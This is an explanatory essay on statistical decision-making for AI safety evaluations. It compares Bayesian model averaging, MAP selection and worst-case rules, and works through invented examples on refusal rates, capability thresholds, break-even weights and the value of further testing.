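The refusal probability is still quite uncertain after only a few attempts. By this formula, ten refusals in ten attempts give only a 69% chance that the refusal probability exceeds 95%, while 50 in 50 give a 98% chance. With a uniform prior, the chances are 43% and 93%, so the choice of prior matters much more with ten attempts than with 50.

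The right summary also depends on the threat. If a system refuses a request 95% of the time, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance. An attacker can also choose the request that the system refuses least often, so the lowest refusal probability is more relevant than the average. Longjohn and colleagues treat the requests as unrelated. A nested structure like those in HiBayES would pull the lowest estimate toward the others, which could partly hide the weakness if each request was tested only a few times.

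### A decision at a danger threshold

Luettgau and colleagues imagine a benchmark on which a score above 25% would be concerning. They point out that a score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one of 25.1%, and argue for a criterion based on probabilities.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system would score above 25% at high reasoning effort, but has tested it only at lower effort because that is cheaper. In this invented example, three structures fit the results. As effort increases, the score levels off in the plateau structure, rises more and more slowly in the slowing structure, and keeps climbing in the rising structure. Each structure gives an estimate of the high-effort score with a standard deviation of 2 points.

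| Structure | Posterior weight | Estimated score | Probability of exceeding 25% | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 45% | 20.9% | 2% | 0.9 points |
| Slowing | 35% | 21.7% | 5% | 1.75 points |
| Rising | 20% | 24.5% | 40% | 8.0 points |

MAP selection gives 2%, and BMA gives about 10.7%. If precautions are justified above 5%, an evaluator who uses MAP selection deploys the system without them, while one who uses BMA does not. Checking the interval wouldn't have helped the first evaluator, because the plateau structure's 95% interval (17.0% to 24.8%) excludes the threshold.

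The evaluator has to average the probabilities, not the scores. Using the average score of 21.9% with a standard deviation of 2 points would give a 6% chance of exceeding 25%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 10.7%. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* describes a similar problem in medicine, where putting average parameter values into a nonlinear model doesn't give the average result.

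### Why a low-weight structure can decide

The 5% cutoff comes from the costs. If precautions cost C and prevent a harm that would cost L, they are worth taking when

probability of harm > C / L

A cutoff of 5% means the loss from the harm is 20 times the loss from taking precautions. If we set the loss from precautions at 1, the expected loss without them is 0.4 under the plateau structure, 1 under the slowing structure and 8 under the rising structure. The weighted average is 2.1, so taking precautions has the lower expected loss.

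The rising structure could have much less weight and still decide the matter. Without it, the other two structures average 3.3%. The weight it needs to bring the average up to the cutoff is

(5 − 3.3) / (40 − 3.3) = 4.6%

This break-even weight depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which statistical cutoffs don't take into account. Suppose precautions were justified above 4% and the rising structure had a weight of 2%. The average would be just over 4%, enough to justify precautions. But Occam's window would discard the rising structure, because its weight is less than a twentieth of the plateau structure's, and the average would fall to 3.3%. When one mistake would be much worse than the other, the analyst should check what a structure implies before discarding it.

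Unequal losses don't always favor caution. If the loss from taking precautions is half the loss from the harm, precautions are justified only when the probability of harm is above 50%, and it wouldn't be even if the rising structure were certain to be right.

In health economics, according to *Using Parameter Constraints to Choose State Structures in Cost-Effectiveness Modelling*, the choice of model structure changed the recommendations of models for breast cancer and for chickenpox vaccination.

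### What the average hides

If the risk had been 10.7% under all three structures, the expected loss would be the same, so the evaluator should take the same precautions, but the next step would be different.

If every model gave a risk of 10.7%, that figure could come from an estimated score of 22.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Using four times as many independent test items at the same effort would halve the standard deviation. If the estimate stayed at 22.5%, the risk would fall to 0.6%, and the evaluator could drop the precautions.

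With the three structures in the table, the same extra items would have less effect. If the estimates and weights stayed the same, the risk under the rising structure would fall only from 40% to 31%, and the average would be 6.2%, still above the cutoff. The evaluator needs evidence about what happens at high effort, which more items at low effort may not provide.

### Reporting the average, the range and the driver

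A report could state in a few lines that the averaged risk is 10.7%, that the estimates from individual structures range from 2% to 40%, and that the rising structure contributes three-quarters of the averaged risk. It could add that precautions remain justified unless that structure's weight is below 4.6%.

Reporting only the range "2% to 40%" isn't enough, because readers can pick whichever end they prefer. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* observes that health economists usually present results under several sets of assumptions without formally indicating how plausible each one is. Their problem resembles forecasting AI progress, because they extrapolate from trials of a few years to whole lifetimes.

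A single figure is also inadequate. Manski's *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* argues for being open with policymakers about uncertainty, and Nguyen's *Confidence in Covid-19 models* (2024) warns against presenting raw model outputs as direct projections when policy decisions depend on them.

Food-safety regulators have already adopted averaging for a similar problem. They fit curves to data from animal experiments to find the dose at which a chemical has a small, specified effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* made model averaging the preferred way to calculate the interval around that dose. The authority's later *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommended moving to Bayesian methods.

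The main objection is that the weights may be unreliable. They can swing between extremes when every structure is wrong, and they depend on the priors and on which candidates the analyst lists. The break-even weight partly answers this objection, because the evaluator only needs to know whether the rising structure's weight is plausibly above 4.6%, not whether it is 20% or 35%. Equal weights, for example, would give an average of 15.7% and the same decision. But if plausible weights fall on both sides of the break-even point, the average can't determine the decision.

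### The case for worst-case rules

An evaluator who distrusts the weights can use the worst-case rule, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald and needs no weights. They judge each action by its highest expected loss under any of the structures. In the example, that loss is 8 without precautions, under the rising structure. With precautions the loss is 1 under every structure, so the rule favors precautions. The rule is attractive when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can defend the weights.

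The worst-case rule ignores evidence about which structure is right. If new data cut the rising structure's weight to 0.1%, the average would fall to 3.3%, but the worst-case rule would still require precautions for as long as that structure stayed on the list. Anyone could therefore block a deployment by adding an alarming structure to the list.

The rule doesn't always favor caution either. Withholding an AI system could also do harm, for instance if defenders would have used it to find security flaws. Suppose a fourth structure, with a weight of 1%, puts the loss from precautions at 10. The worst-case loss is then 10 with precautions and still 8 without them, so the rule now favors deployment. The average loss from precautions rises only from 1 to 1.09, and BMA still favors them.

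The plain worst-case rule also considers only the listed structures. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, use a version that allows for the possibility that all of them are wrong. The value of an action a is

V(a) = min_p { Σ_s u(a, s) p(s) + (1/λ) min_k R(p ‖ q_k) }

In this formula, s is a possible state of the world, u is the utility of the outcome, and q_k is the probability distribution under structure k. The minimum runs over every distribution p, including those that fit no listed structure. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes p for being far from the nearest listed structure. A larger λ means more concern that the list is wrong, and as λ approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary worst-case rule.

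In the example, if the list contained only one structure, with a probability q of harm, the loss without precautions would be

(1/λ) log(1 − q + q e^(20λ))

For the plateau structure, where q is 2%, this loss is 0.7 if λ is 0.05 and 1.2 if λ is 0.1. Taking precautions has a loss of 1, so the evaluator would skip them in the first case and take them in the second, even though the only structure on the list is the reassuring one. The rule can therefore guard against a missing structure, but the decision depends heavily on λ. Ghirri and colleagues describe λ as a matter of taste, which makes it hard for a developer and a regulator to agree on a value.

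They applied these ideas to climate policy and found that concern about misspecification led to stricter carbon budgets and less reliance on temporarily overshooting them. They also gave a Bayesian version, in which a structure's prior probability is the probability that it is the best approximation, not that it is true. Ordinary averaging is the special case with no concern that the structures or the prior are misspecified.

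For most evaluations, the average with its break-even weight seems the better default, because it responds to evidence and shows readers what the decision depends on. The worst-case rule is most useful as a check. If it disagrees with the average, the evaluator should find out which structure causes the disagreement and how good the reasons are for including it.

### How averaging can dilute a warning

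Averaging can also make an evaluator less cautious than the evidence warrants. Suppose a well-tested structure puts the risk at 12%. An analyst adds nine variants of a structure that nobody has checked, each of which puts it at 1%. All ten have equal prior probabilities, and the data favor the tested structure over each variant by two to one. The average is then

(2 × 12 + 9 × 1) / 11 = 3%

This is below the cutoff, so the evaluator skips the precautions. MAP selection would have reported 12% and led to the safer decision.

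A dilution prior, which treats the nine variants as one family, raises the average to 8.3%. But an unchecked family still gets half of the prior probability just by being on the list, so the analyst also needs a reason to include each structure. For instance, there is little reason to give any weight to a structure in which GPT-4o mini refuses all 100 harmful requests at the same rate, since Longjohn and colleagues found that it almost always refuses most of them and almost never refuses at least one.

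Analysts should settle the list of structures before anyone calculates the risk. A developer who wants to release a system has an incentive to add reassuring structures, and a critic has an incentive to add alarming ones. This is harder to do when they don't yet know whether each structure would raise or lower the risk estimate.

### Choosing the next test

Longjohn and colleagues tested a program that, after every answer, picked the prompt expected to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts passed a given threshold. In a comparison of two systems' answers to 80 prompts, the estimate of this number was fairly stable after an average of 35 answers per prompt, whereas it was still changing after 50 when the prompts were taken in turn. The method had no clear advantage for refusals, probably because most requests produced similar results.

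Reducing uncertainty is only worthwhile if it could change the decision. Health economists measure its value with the expected value of perfect information. *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* explains that this depends on both the probability of a wrong decision and the size of the resulting loss. In the threshold example, learning which structure is right would change the decision only if it were the plateau structure. The evaluator would then skip the precautions and save 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The plateau structure has a weight of 45%, so the information is worth 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, or 27% of the cost of precautions. If all the structures favored the same decision, the information would be worth nothing. *Value of Information* extends such calculations to hierarchical models, the type that HiBayES uses.

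Real tests give imperfect information. The table compares two invented ones, counting only what their results reveal about the structures:

| | More runs at low effort | New runs at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high score under the plateau structure | 10% | 10% |
| Chance under the slowing structure | 90% | 10% |
| Chance under the rising structure | 50% | 90% |
| Averaged risk after a high score | 12.3% | 28.7% |
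| Averaged risk after a low score | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Value, as a share of the cost of precautions | 0% | 10% |

The high-effort runs are the better choice, even though they barely distinguish the two most probable structures. They separate both from the rising structure, and a low score would bring the risk below the 5% cutoff. The low-effort runs separate the two most probable structures very well, but they can't change the decision because the risk stays above the cutoff whatever the result.

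The high-effort test helps only if it is accurate enough. If the rising structure gave an 80% chance of a high score instead of 90%, a low score would leave the risk at 5.2%, and the test would not help with this decision. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars at high effort, so the evaluator should also check that the runs would cost less than a tenth as much as the precautions.
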